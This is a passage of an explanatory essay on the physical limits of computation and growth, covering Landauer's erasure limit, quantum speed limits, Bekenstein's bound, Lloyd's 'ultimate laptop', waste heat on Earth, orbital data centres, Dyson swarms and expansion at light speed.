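A few enthusiasts use the growth trend itself as evidence for new physics. They argue that complexity has grown faster and faster throughout history and that merely settling the galaxy would be a dramatic slowdown, so civilisations will probably learn to engineer space-time and create new universes. But chips improved for decades because engineers could keep shrinking parts that were much larger than atoms, which predicts both the past growth and its end. Someone who expects unknown physics to sustain the trend predicts the same past growth, so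 that growth can't favour their view over the ordinary one.

The argument from history has some merit, because one famous conservation law turned out to have an exception. Physicists had assumed for decades that nature doesn't distinguish left from right, a principle called the conservation of parity. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested it in the weak interactions, which cause the kind of decay that had worried Bohr. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues ran the test and found that parity fails there. Anyone who hopes to find another exception would do best to look where nobody has tested the laws yet, such as inside black holes or in the first instants of the universe. The speed limit on signals and the conservation of energy, by contrast, have passed a great many tests under the conditions in which people build computers.

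## Limits on computation derived from physics

When Naam asked the Extropians for numerical bounds on a superintelligence, physicists had already worked out limits on the heat a computer gives off, the operations it can perform each second and the bits it can hold. Relativity also limits how quickly its parts can exchange signals. Some of these limits are firmer than others, and physicists still disagree about how to apply the limit on operations.

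### The heat of erasing a bit

In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release some heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains that von Neumann was wrong. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that only operations that lose information have to release heat.

Imagine a box that contains one gas molecule and has a removable wall across the middle. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, somebody has to get the molecule to the left side without knowing where it started. They can take out the wall and push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature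 into energy. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives

W = kT ln 2.

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, because the box stays at the temperature of the room. All the work therefore goes into the room as heat. At room temperature, this heat is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one watt would power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

A cleverer mechanism for erasing a bit would still produce heat, because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. If the memory no longer shows whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they might be in, rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

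The formula assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. Bits that are 0 nine times out of ten take less than half as much energy to erase, on average. Some philosophers of physics, notably John Norton, think the standard proofs assume too much, but experiments support the result. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic glass bead. The more slowly they erased it, the closer the average heat released came to Landauer's figure.

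Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, it takes a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. This doesn't help on Earth, where a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the machine saved. Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed in 2011 that a device could in principle erase bits using angular momentum instead of energy, but it would still have to transfer the entropy elsewhere.

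### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit would not apply to a computer that never erased information. An ordinary AND gate does erase information. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

The Toffoli gate avoids this by having three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. Engineers could build any digital computation out of such gates, but the machine would fill up with intermediate results that it could not throw away.

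In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear a computation's intermediate results from memory. The computer runs the program, keeps every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. Then it runs the program backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. In principle, the computer can also return the energy it took from its battery to drive the gates.

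This procedure takes about twice as long as the original program and needs enough memory to hold the whole history of the run. Bennett later cut the memory by clearing the history in stages. Sandberg reports that a program that takes T steps and S bits can run reversibly in time proportional to T, with memory proportional to S × T^a, where a can be arbitrarily small. For a billion steps and a = 0.1, the memory grows about eightfold. A smaller a requires more recomputing, so the program takes longer. The hardware also has to run slowly, because in most designs the heat per operation falls only in proportion to the speed.

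Errors are harder to avoid, and correcting one erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into a single right state. Engineers can make errors rarer by raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance that thermal noise pushes a bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier about as strong as a molecular bond, 10⁻¹⁹ joules, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature, and doubling the barrier reduces it to 10⁻²¹. The machine has to give off only kT ln 2 of energy for each error it corrects, not the energy of the barrier.

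Sandberg points out that a reversible computer can undo its own calculations but not the events it observes, so a machine that keeps observing will eventually have to erase some of its records or find more memory. He concludes that large computers will need energy to correct errors, make observations and carry out repairs, though fairly modest amounts. Landauer's limit therefore restricts the erasure of information, not the total amount of calculation.

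### Operations per second

The energy available to a computer also limits its speed, even if the computer recovers all of it afterwards. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann estimated that no computer, living or artificial, could process more than about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. His estimate amounts to converting the mass into energy with E = mc² and dividing by Planck's constant h, which relates energy to frequency. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Landauer distrusted this whole style of argument. In a remark that Sandberg quotes, he wrote that anybody could make it sound convincing over lunch, but that it caused trouble when people published it.

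Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, supplied a proof. They asked how quickly a quantum system can move from one state to another that a measurement could always tell apart from it. If E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have, the move takes at least

t = h/4E.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies Eₙ, and each part rotates like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. If pₙ is the share of part n, the overlap between the state at the start and at time t is

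S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h).

The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) = 0. For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every part gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

A system that flips between two states can reach this limit. One that runs through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h steps per second. Adding a joule of energy to a computer can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Physicists had known since 1945 that the spread of a system's energy imposes a similar limit, but the spread can be enormous even when the average is small. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) combined the two limits and showed that nobody can derive a stricter one from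 the same two quantities.

This is a theorem of quantum mechanics about isolated systems. In 2021 Gal Ness and colleagues timed the motion of trapped caesium atoms and found that it stayed within both limits. But the theorem limits computers only if we assume that each operation takes the machine to a state perfectly distinguishable from the last.

### Doubts about the energy limit

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption can fail. The stages of a computation can be pictured as a row, with one gate acting at each step along it. An ordinary computer is at one stage at a time, but Jordan's quantum computer is in a superposition of many neighbouring stages, like a broad wave travelling along the row. When the wave advances by one stage, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the machine's state hardly changes.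 For a program of G gates, Jordan makes the wave about G stages wide, so the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states between start and finish, however large G is.

The gates in such a machine act in the right order even though the timing of each gate is very uncertain, because the timings are all correlated. Jordan adds idle stages at both ends of the row so that no gate has acted when the program starts, and a measurement at the end will probably find that all of them have. In his worked example, that probability is at least 88%.

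The number of gates per second per joule can therefore grow without limit. But if the forces between the parts stay at a fixed strength, a longer program reduces the machine's energy use without making it run faster. Jordan leaves open whether a machine could gain unlimited speed with both its energy and its forces bounded, and whether a machine like his could work despite noise. He doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed.

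Jordan suggests that the speed of light and a maximum density of parts might restore a limit. If neighbouring parts are about an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres), light takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to pass between them, so a pair couldn't exchange signals more than about 3 × 10¹⁸ times a second. In summarising Jordan's result, the 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* agrees that energy alone isn't enough to determine how fast a computer can run.

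Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, found a simpler exception. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and its possible states form the surface of a sphere on which only opposite points are perfectly distinguishable. Suppose a computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and has to count the 1s, divide the count by 200, and name a number, either 0 or 100, that is not the remainder. An ordinary computer keeps a running count in bits and has to flip at least one of them for each 1. Sinitsyn's qubit turns by only 1.8 degrees for each 1, a hundredth of a full flip, so it can work a hundred times faster with equally strong control fields.

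At the end, remainders of 0 and 100 leave the qubit at opposite points, so a single measurement rules out one of those two remainders. For any other remainder the result is unpredictable, but either answer is correct. Sinitsyn concedes that the problem looks artificial, and the method works only because nobody needs the running count. Still, it confirms Jordan's point that an operation doesn't have to produce a distinguishable state.

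### Bits in a given space

Memory has a limit too. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. This is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram and metre of radius. By this formula Sandberg calculates that a proton could hold only 44 bits.

Bekenstein argued for his limit by imagining a box full of information being lowered into a black hole. The box's entropy disappears from the outside world, but the black hole grows, and physicists assign it an entropy proportional to its surface area. If total entropy never falls, the box can't have contained more entropy than the hole gained. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected in 1982 that radiation near the hole would buoy up the box and preserve the second law of thermodynamics without any such limit.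 In 2008 Horacio Casini derived a version of the limit from quantum field theory, without using black holes. The limit is now close to a theorem where gravity is weak, though it depends on careful definitions of the energy and entropy in a region.

The limit also counters the young Yudkowsky's appeal to the endless digits of real numbers. Those digits are useless as memory if no measurement can tell neighbouring values apart, and quantum uncertainty limits how finely anyone can distinguish the states of a finite system.

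A memory can store more if it has more energy or more space, but too much energy in a given space will collapse it into a black hole. A black hole's capacity is proportional to its surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. For less extreme systems, Bekenstein's limit is far above the capacity that ordinary thermodynamics gives. For example, the limit for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

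### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits together to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Converting all its mass into energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as 21 million tons of TNT. At the two-state rate of 4E/h, the computer performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The rate would be half that for a long series of different states, and a quarter of it by Bremermann's formula. Dividing the energy among more gates does not change the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion.

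The memory calculation explains why the laptop would resemble a fireball. Most of the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. Using all of it would require turning the matter into radiation. A litre of radiation with that much energy has a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, nearly forty times that of the Sun's core. Its entropy is 4E/3T, or about 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Each bit corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, so the laptop can hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To an outside observer, it would look like a piece of the Big Bang, but Lloyd assumes that its exact state is perfectly controlled throughout.

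This assumption is far more doubtful than the formulas. Ordinary matter doesn't just turn into light, because in every process physicists have observed, protons and neutrons disappear only together with their antiparticles. Lloyd sets this rule aside, arguing that black holes probably break it. Nobody knows how to contain the fireball or make it run a program. Jordan's objection also applies here. It removes the proof that a kilogram of matter couldn't exceed Lloyd's figure, but it doesn't show how one could, because Jordan doesn't count the energy in the mass of his qubits.

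Even with a perfect container, the laptop would have to expel errors as radiation through its small surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that rate it would still need to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the power of the Sun. He infers that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

His more modest design leaves the kilogram as ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, for about 10²⁵ bits. Electrical forces between nuclei and electrons could change each bit about 10¹⁵ times per second, giving 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. This is ten orders of magnitude slower than the fireball but much more plausible, although getting data in and out would be slow. At 10¹² bits per second, reading even 10²³ bits would take thousands of years.

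Lloyd also considers squeezing the kilogram into a black hole 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It would compute as fast as the fireball but hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't have, to know whether anyone could program it or read the answer from its radiation.

### Signal delay inside a large mind

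In the fireball, a bit can change about ten billion times while light crosses the litre, so most parts work without current information from the others. Any large, fast mind has the same problem, because no signal travels faster than light. This limit comes from relativity and assumes nothing about how the mind works except that its parts have to communicate.

The table gives the time light takes to cross three distances, and how long the wait would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. Signals in wires and fibres are slower.

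| Distance | Light's crossing time | Apparent wait for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A chip 2 centimetres wide | 0.07 billionths of a second | 0.07 thousandths of a second |
| The Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| The Earth to the Sun | 8 minutes 19 seconds | 16 years |

Sandberg measures signal delay as the ratio of the time a signal takes to cross a system to the time its elements take to change state. For the human brain the ratio is about 1, because the brain is about a tenth of a metre across, its signals travel at up to about 100 metres per second, and its neurons change state in thousandths of a second. He estimates that a mind which thinks as a whole on a human timescale, about a tenth of a second, could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. A mind a million times faster would have to fit into 30 metres, and one a billion times faster into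 3 centimetres.

Sandberg's "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets or larger, show how communication delays grow with a computer's size. One of them, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that could bear its own weight. Its elements switch in a trillionth of a second, during which light travels 0.3 millimetres. Sandberg therefore builds it from nodes of that width, so that each can work as a unit. A signal takes 0.03 seconds, or thirty billion switching times, to travel from the centre to the surface.

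Sandberg gives each node in Zeus 100 connections. Only one of them is long, but these long connections take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, so the design has a layer of nodes a little over a kilometre thick around a planet-sized mass of cables.

Faster parts make the problem worse. Chronos, another of Sandberg's designs, is a ball of quark matter only about 100 kilometres in radius, but its parts switch in about 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so its ratio is ten billion times that of Zeus. Chronos is best taken as an illustration. Its core has a mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, and without rotation that much matter would form a black hole slightly larger than the Sun. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent the collapse, which is very hard to believe for an object so small.

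A large mind could cope with delay as people do. Parts of the human brain handle reflexes and perception quickly, while slower processes supervise them. Sandberg suggests that a planet-sized mind could have many such layers, with the highest thinking slowly and the lowest reacting at once. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers an agent that stations copies of itself in distant places to respond to local events. The copies can act quickly on their own, but they have to wait for messages to decide together. Computer scientists have proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement in a finite time. Takahashi grants that waiting usually solves this in practice.

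Light speed therefore limits how much computing can contribute to a single quick decision, but not the total amount of thinking, because any number of separate minds can work at the same time. Whether a planet full of loosely connected nodes would be one mind or a civilisation is partly a matter of definition.

### What quantum computers change

Quantum computers are subject to all these limits, and some small ones already run at the speed limit set by energy. In early machines that stored bits on atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, each bit flipped as fast as its energy in the field allowed. These machines were slow because that energy is tiny compared with the energy in the mass of the nuclei.

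Quantum computers can reduce the number of operations that some tasks require. The best known method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer takes time that grows almost exponentially with the number of digits, while Peter Shor's 1994 quantum method takes time that grows only as a power of that number. Quantum computers can also simulate other quantum systems efficiently. An ordinary computer may need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers to describe 300 qubits exactly, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a quantum computer needs only about 300 qubits. It can't use them as a vast memory, because measuring 300 qubits yields at most 300 bits.

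For many other tasks the gain is smaller. To find one marked item in an unsorted list of a trillion, an ordinary computer checks half the list on average, while a quantum computer needs roughly a million steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better on a list with no structure. Most experts therefore doubt that quantum computers could quickly solve every hard puzzle whose answer is easy to check, such as finding the best timetable, but nobody has proved that they can't.

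A quantum computation is reversible until somebody measures the result, so its ordinary steps avoid the minimum energy loss that Landauer's principle sets for erasing information. But today's quantum hardware makes frequent errors, and each round of correction produces information about the errors that the machine eventually has to erase.

### Operations and intelligence

In *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, a post on a later Extropian mailing list, Resch (2023) argues that Lloyd's limits imply a physical limit on intelligence, since intelligence depends on computation and memory. He is right in a weak sense, because a machine with finitely many bits and operations can do only finitely many different things. But calculating the limit would require knowing how much intelligence a given amount of computation can produce, and nobody knows that.

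The physical limits apply to the number of changes of state, whether or not the changes are useful. Lloyd calculates that when two heavy nuclei collide in a particle accelerator, the debris performs about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits, but these operations compute only the outcome of the collision itself. Sandberg leaves aside the limits that come from mathematics and software, which he suspects may be harder to overcome than the physical ones.

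Takahashi argues that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic benefits, because the work a problem requires often grows exponentially with its size. For example, if a chess program considers every legal move, and each further move it looks ahead multiplies the positions by 30, a computer a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further. But Takahashi overgeneralises, because for some problems the work grows more slowly. If it grows as the cube of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle problems a hundred times larger. The benefit also depends on the method. A chess program that discards bad moves early, so that the positions only double with each move, could look about twenty moves further ahead on the faster computer.

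In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. If Lloyd's laptop could examine a whole game in one operation, it would need about 2 × 10⁶⁹ seconds to examine them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, because it ignores almost all of those games.

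## Limits set by energy, heat and distance

Almost all the energy that goes into a computer comes out as heat. Lloyd's fireball would have to shed more heat than the Sun does. A civilisation of ordinary machines would face a similar problem if it kept growing, because it would need more and more energy and somewhere to put the heat. It could look for both on Earth, then around the Sun, and finally among other stars, where distance becomes the main obstacle.

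### Sunlight and waste heat on Earth

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much. The planet reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, an average of 238 watts per square metre of its surface. It stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount back into space as infrared light.

According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the law to work out the Earth's heat balance. With present-day values it is

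238 + Q = τσT⁴,

where Q is the waste heat from human activity in watts per square metre, T is the surface temperature, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and τ is a factor of about 0.61 that allows for the greenhouse effect. The surface now averages about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. One degree more is a rise of 0.35%, and because of the fourth power, the heat radiated goes up by four times that percentage, or 1.4%. That is 3.3 watts per square metre, or about 1,700 terawatts over the whole globe. Humanity would therefore have to produce about 85 times as much heat as it does now to warm the surface by one degree.

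The true figure is probably lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If such feedbacks match climate scientists' central estimates, 600 or 700 terawatts would eventually be enough. Waste heat is a minor problem today, adding about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the human-caused greenhouse effect.

The amount of warming also depends on where the energy comes from. A fusion reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in seawater, so all of it is new heat. Power beamed down from satellites is new heat too, because that sunlight would have missed the Earth. But sunlight that falls on a solar panel on the ground would have reached the Earth anyway, so the panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and efficient panel adds only 0.3 units of heat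 per unit of power if it covers a surface that reflects 30% of the light.

Real panels have less of an advantage. A black panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity adds 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity on ground that bright. A 40% efficient fusion plant adds more, 2.5 units, but a good beam from space probably adds less. Over dark ocean, which reflects about 6% of the light, the same panel adds only 0.3 units. Ground solar is also limited, because black panels over the entire planet would absorb all 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and make the surface about 27 degrees hotter.

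Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and at about 42 degrees the planet could start losing its water to space. By their formula, the first takes about 10,000 terawatts of waste heat and the second about 88,000. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the second level would come only 72 years after the first. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which for humanity was around 1800.

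### How firm the deadline is

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical trend and amounts to a tenfold increase each century. Earth's surface would then reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy presents this as an absurd result, not a prediction, to show that growth in energy use on Earth has to end within a few centuries at most.

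Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, replace the boiling point with a runaway greenhouse effect as the limit, which climate models produce after a much smaller increase in heating. That shortens the deadline to about 300 years. But they point out that energy use has grown partly because population has. From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73%, and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by about 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year and the deadline would be more than a thousand years away, though in some of their models it never arrives.

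This reassurance depends on the workers being people. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if AI can replace human labour, investors can add workers by building more computers. A lower birth rate would then do little to slow the economy. They think explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, has about an even chance of happening by the end of the century.

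Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that Earth's surface would reach boiling point in 67 years if the world's entire energy use grew at 15% a year, AI's recent growth rate. A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), calls this an upper bound, since people would die long before the oceans boiled. But AI accounts for only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and at 15% a year it would need roughly 40 years to reach today's total energy use. Adding those 40 years to the 67 puts the limit more than a century away, even if AI's growth never slows.

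Technology could relax the limit for a while. A sunshade in space could block sunlight to make room for waste heat, but even with all sunlight blocked, the Earth could shed only about 121,000 terawatts at its present temperature. Energy use growing at 3% a year would reach that level in less than 300 years. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to loosen such constraints at first, then use up the gain quickly if it also speeds up growth. For example, a tenfold improvement in efficiency offsets 78 years of growth at 3% a year, but less than 9 years at 30%.

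All these deadlines assume that growth requires more energy. Murphy doubts that an economy can grow for long without using more. If energy and materials stopped growing when they made up half the economy, and the economy still grew tenfold each century, they would make up 5% of it after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and fuel would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more, so one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. This is a good argument about economies, but it doesn't show that a machine needs more energy to become more intelligent. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a pair of essays by Sandberg, leaves open whether superintelligence would take an enormous computation or a few clever insights. If a few insights were enough, the singularity could be "quiet" and use little energy.

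### Computers in orbit

Abbot and Malani note that moving industry into space would avoid the waste-heat limit, because the heat would never reach the Earth's surface. Companies already want to do this with computers. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), SpaceX has asked the US Federal Communications Commission to approve one million data-centre satellites, and its filing specifies 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity per year. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600. (Smith, who co-wrote the 67-year estimate, works for Blue Origin.)

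A computer in space can cool down only by radiating, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A perfectly black surface at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, emits 459 watts per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 2.2 square kilometres of such surface, or a flat panel of 1.1 square kilometres that radiates from both sides. At 350 kelvin, it would need roughly half that area.

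Engineers' designs need more area than this ideal panel, partly because real radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that one megawatt of computing in orbit requires 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels, or 2.5 and 5.6 square kilometres per gigawatt. The design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) gets rid of about two kilowatts of heat with a two-by-three-metre panel, or three square kilometres per gigawatt.

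*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes heat as a hidden bottleneck. Chips overheat in small spots even when their average temperature is safe, and solar arrays and antennas can block a radiator's view of empty space. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the chips between the solar cells and a radiator of the same area. The physics looks sound. A black panel facing the Sun near the Earth absorbs 1,360 watts per square metre, and if it radiates equally from both sides it settles at about 331 kelvin (58°C), a temperature at which chips can run. Adding computers doesn't make the panel hotter, because the electricity they turn into heat came from the same sunlight.

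Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre would have a mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it could compete with data centres on the ground only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone, on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much. At these masses, 100 gigawatts a year would mean launching at least 3.4 million tonnes a year, while all the world's rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year. Turyshev finds it more credible that computers in orbit will first process data from other spacecraft, which saves sending all of it to the ground.

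Companies are considering orbit because sunlight there is almost continuous, and because getting power lines and permits on the ground is slow and difficult. None of these projects is needed yet to keep the Earth cool, since a hundred gigawatts of extra heat would warm the surface by less than a thousandth of a degree, even with feedbacks.

### The Sun's whole output

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times what reaches the Earth. To use all of it, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with collectors, as the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. Engineers usually imagine a swarm of separate satellites, since a solid shell would be unstable.

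A swarm that caught all the sunlight at the Earth's distance would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, so taking it apart would supply a little over one kilogram per square metre, which is thin but not absurd for a mirror or a solar cell. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 80 minutes, while humanity would take almost three billion years to use it at the present rate.

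Builders could start with a few collectors and use their power to mine material for more. Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg modelled this process in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) and found that machines could take Mercury apart in about three decades. Their model assumes fully automatic mining and manufacturing, which nobody has built, but it requires no new physics.

The swarm would also have to radiate away all the energy it absorbed. If it worked at 300 kelvin and radiated outwards, its surface would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, beyond the orbit of Mars. A smaller swarm would run hotter, and each erased bit would release more heat.

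### Growth at the speed of light

After that, only other stars could supply much more power, and they are far apart. Even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, the volume it occupies grows only as the cube of time. If stars are evenly spread, the number within that volume grows at the same rate, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

Nachtrieb and Smith work out when this happens. If energy use grows at a continuous rate r per year, the volume a civilisation occupies must grow at rate r, so its radius must grow at a third of that rate. A sphere of radius R then has to expand at a speed of rR/3. This reaches the speed of light, c, when

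R = 3c/r.

At 3% growth a year, the radius is about 100 light years. At 30%, it is 11 light years, which takes in only a few dozen stars. At 300%, it is 2.2 light years, too short to reach the nearest other star, which is 4.2 light years away. A civilisation that quadruples its energy use every year would therefore have to stop growing at that rate once it was using all of the Sun's energy.

The table shows how long each stage lasts, starting from 20 terawatts. The last column assumes one star as bright as the Sun per 250 cubic light years. This is generous, because most nearby stars are much dimmer.

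| Growth per year | Years until waste heat warms the Earth by one degree | Years until energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | Further years to the Sun's whole output | Further years until growth needs faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | 307 | 728 | About 330 |
| 30% | 17 | 35 | 82 | About 12 |
| 300% | 3 | 6.5 | 15.5 | None |

The first column of years ignores feedbacks and assumes that all the energy is new heat. None of the figures is very sensitive to the starting point, because a tenfold error in it changes the total by 78 years at 3% annual growth and by less than two years at 300%.

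Growth of 3% a year is slightly above the recent trend in energy use, and 30% is the threshold for explosive growth. Growth of 300% would require machines to build most of the economy with hardly any human help. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year, which is growth of 100%. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* models an automated economy that can grow by up to about 216% a year, or about 350% if energy cost nothing (continuously compounded rates of 1.15 and about 1.5). Even in this model, growth of 300% would require much cheaper energy, and factories would have to sustain that growth for 22 years to use the Sun's whole output.

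Growth slows drastically once the frontier can't move any faster. Doubling a volume takes only 26% more radius, but that means another 260 years after a thousand years of expansion at nearly the speed of light, and another 260,000 after a million. Growth as the cube of time is also too optimistic within our galaxy, which is a disc only about a thousand light years thick near the Sun. A civilisation larger than that would spread mostly sideways, so its resources would grow as the square of time. Memory might grow a little faster than resources, since Bekenstein's limit on information is proportional to radius as well as energy. Sandberg calculates that information could grow as the fourth power of time at most, which is still slower than any exponential.

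Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output, provided each probe could build copies of itself on arrival. Six hours of sunlight is about 8 × 10³⁰ joules, or 13 billion years of humanity's present energy use, so only a civilisation that already had a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could easily supply it. The estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic behind it, because the probes would also have to survive a journey of millions or billions of years and then slow down.

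At 99% of the speed of light, the probes could reach about four billion galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away too fast for anything to reach them. If the acceleration continues, even cubic growth must eventually stop.

### Endless thought on finite energy

A civilisation with a fixed supply of energy might think forever if each thought took less energy than the one before. Dyson argued this in *Time Without End* (1979). He assumed that a colder being thinks more slowly but uses less energy per thought, in proportion to its temperature. The universe gets colder as it expands, so its inhabitants could get colder too.

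Suppose a society has a trillion thoughts in one era, cools to half its temperature, has another trillion in the next era, and so on. If the first era takes one unit of energy, the second takes half a unit and the third a quarter. The total never exceeds two units, but the number of thoughts grows without limit.

Very cold bodies radiate heat poorly, so Dyson's beings couldn't think all the time without warming up. He proposed that they hibernate for longer and longer periods and shed the heat as they slept. Each time their temperature halved, they would think half as fast and be awake half as often, so the same amount of thought would take four times as long. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives off in a matter of hours.

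In 2000 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied that if the expansion of the universe accelerates forever, empty space has a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Beings can't cool below that without running a refrigerator, which takes energy. Each thought would then require a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply would run out after a finite number of thoughts.

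Krauss and Starkman also thought that Dyson's plan would fail even if the expansion of the universe were not accelerating. A system with limited energy and size has only a limited number of distinguishable states, so its thoughts must eventually repeat. The hibernating beings would also need an alarm clock that worked forever on less and less energy. Dyson answered that these arguments ruled out only digital life, and that a being that stored its memories in continuous quantities might escape them.

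Bekenstein's limit makes this answer doubtful for a being of fixed size, because it applies to analogue memories too. But the limit rises with radius, so a society that kept spreading out could keep adding memory without using more energy. Dyson's hope therefore has some chance in a universe that expands without accelerating. If the acceleration lasts, Krauss and Starkman are probably right, because there is a maximum distance over which the parts of a society can stay in touch, and a minimum temperature. Their limit is still very high. If a civilisation could convert all the Sun's mass into energy, it could erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits at that minimum temperature.

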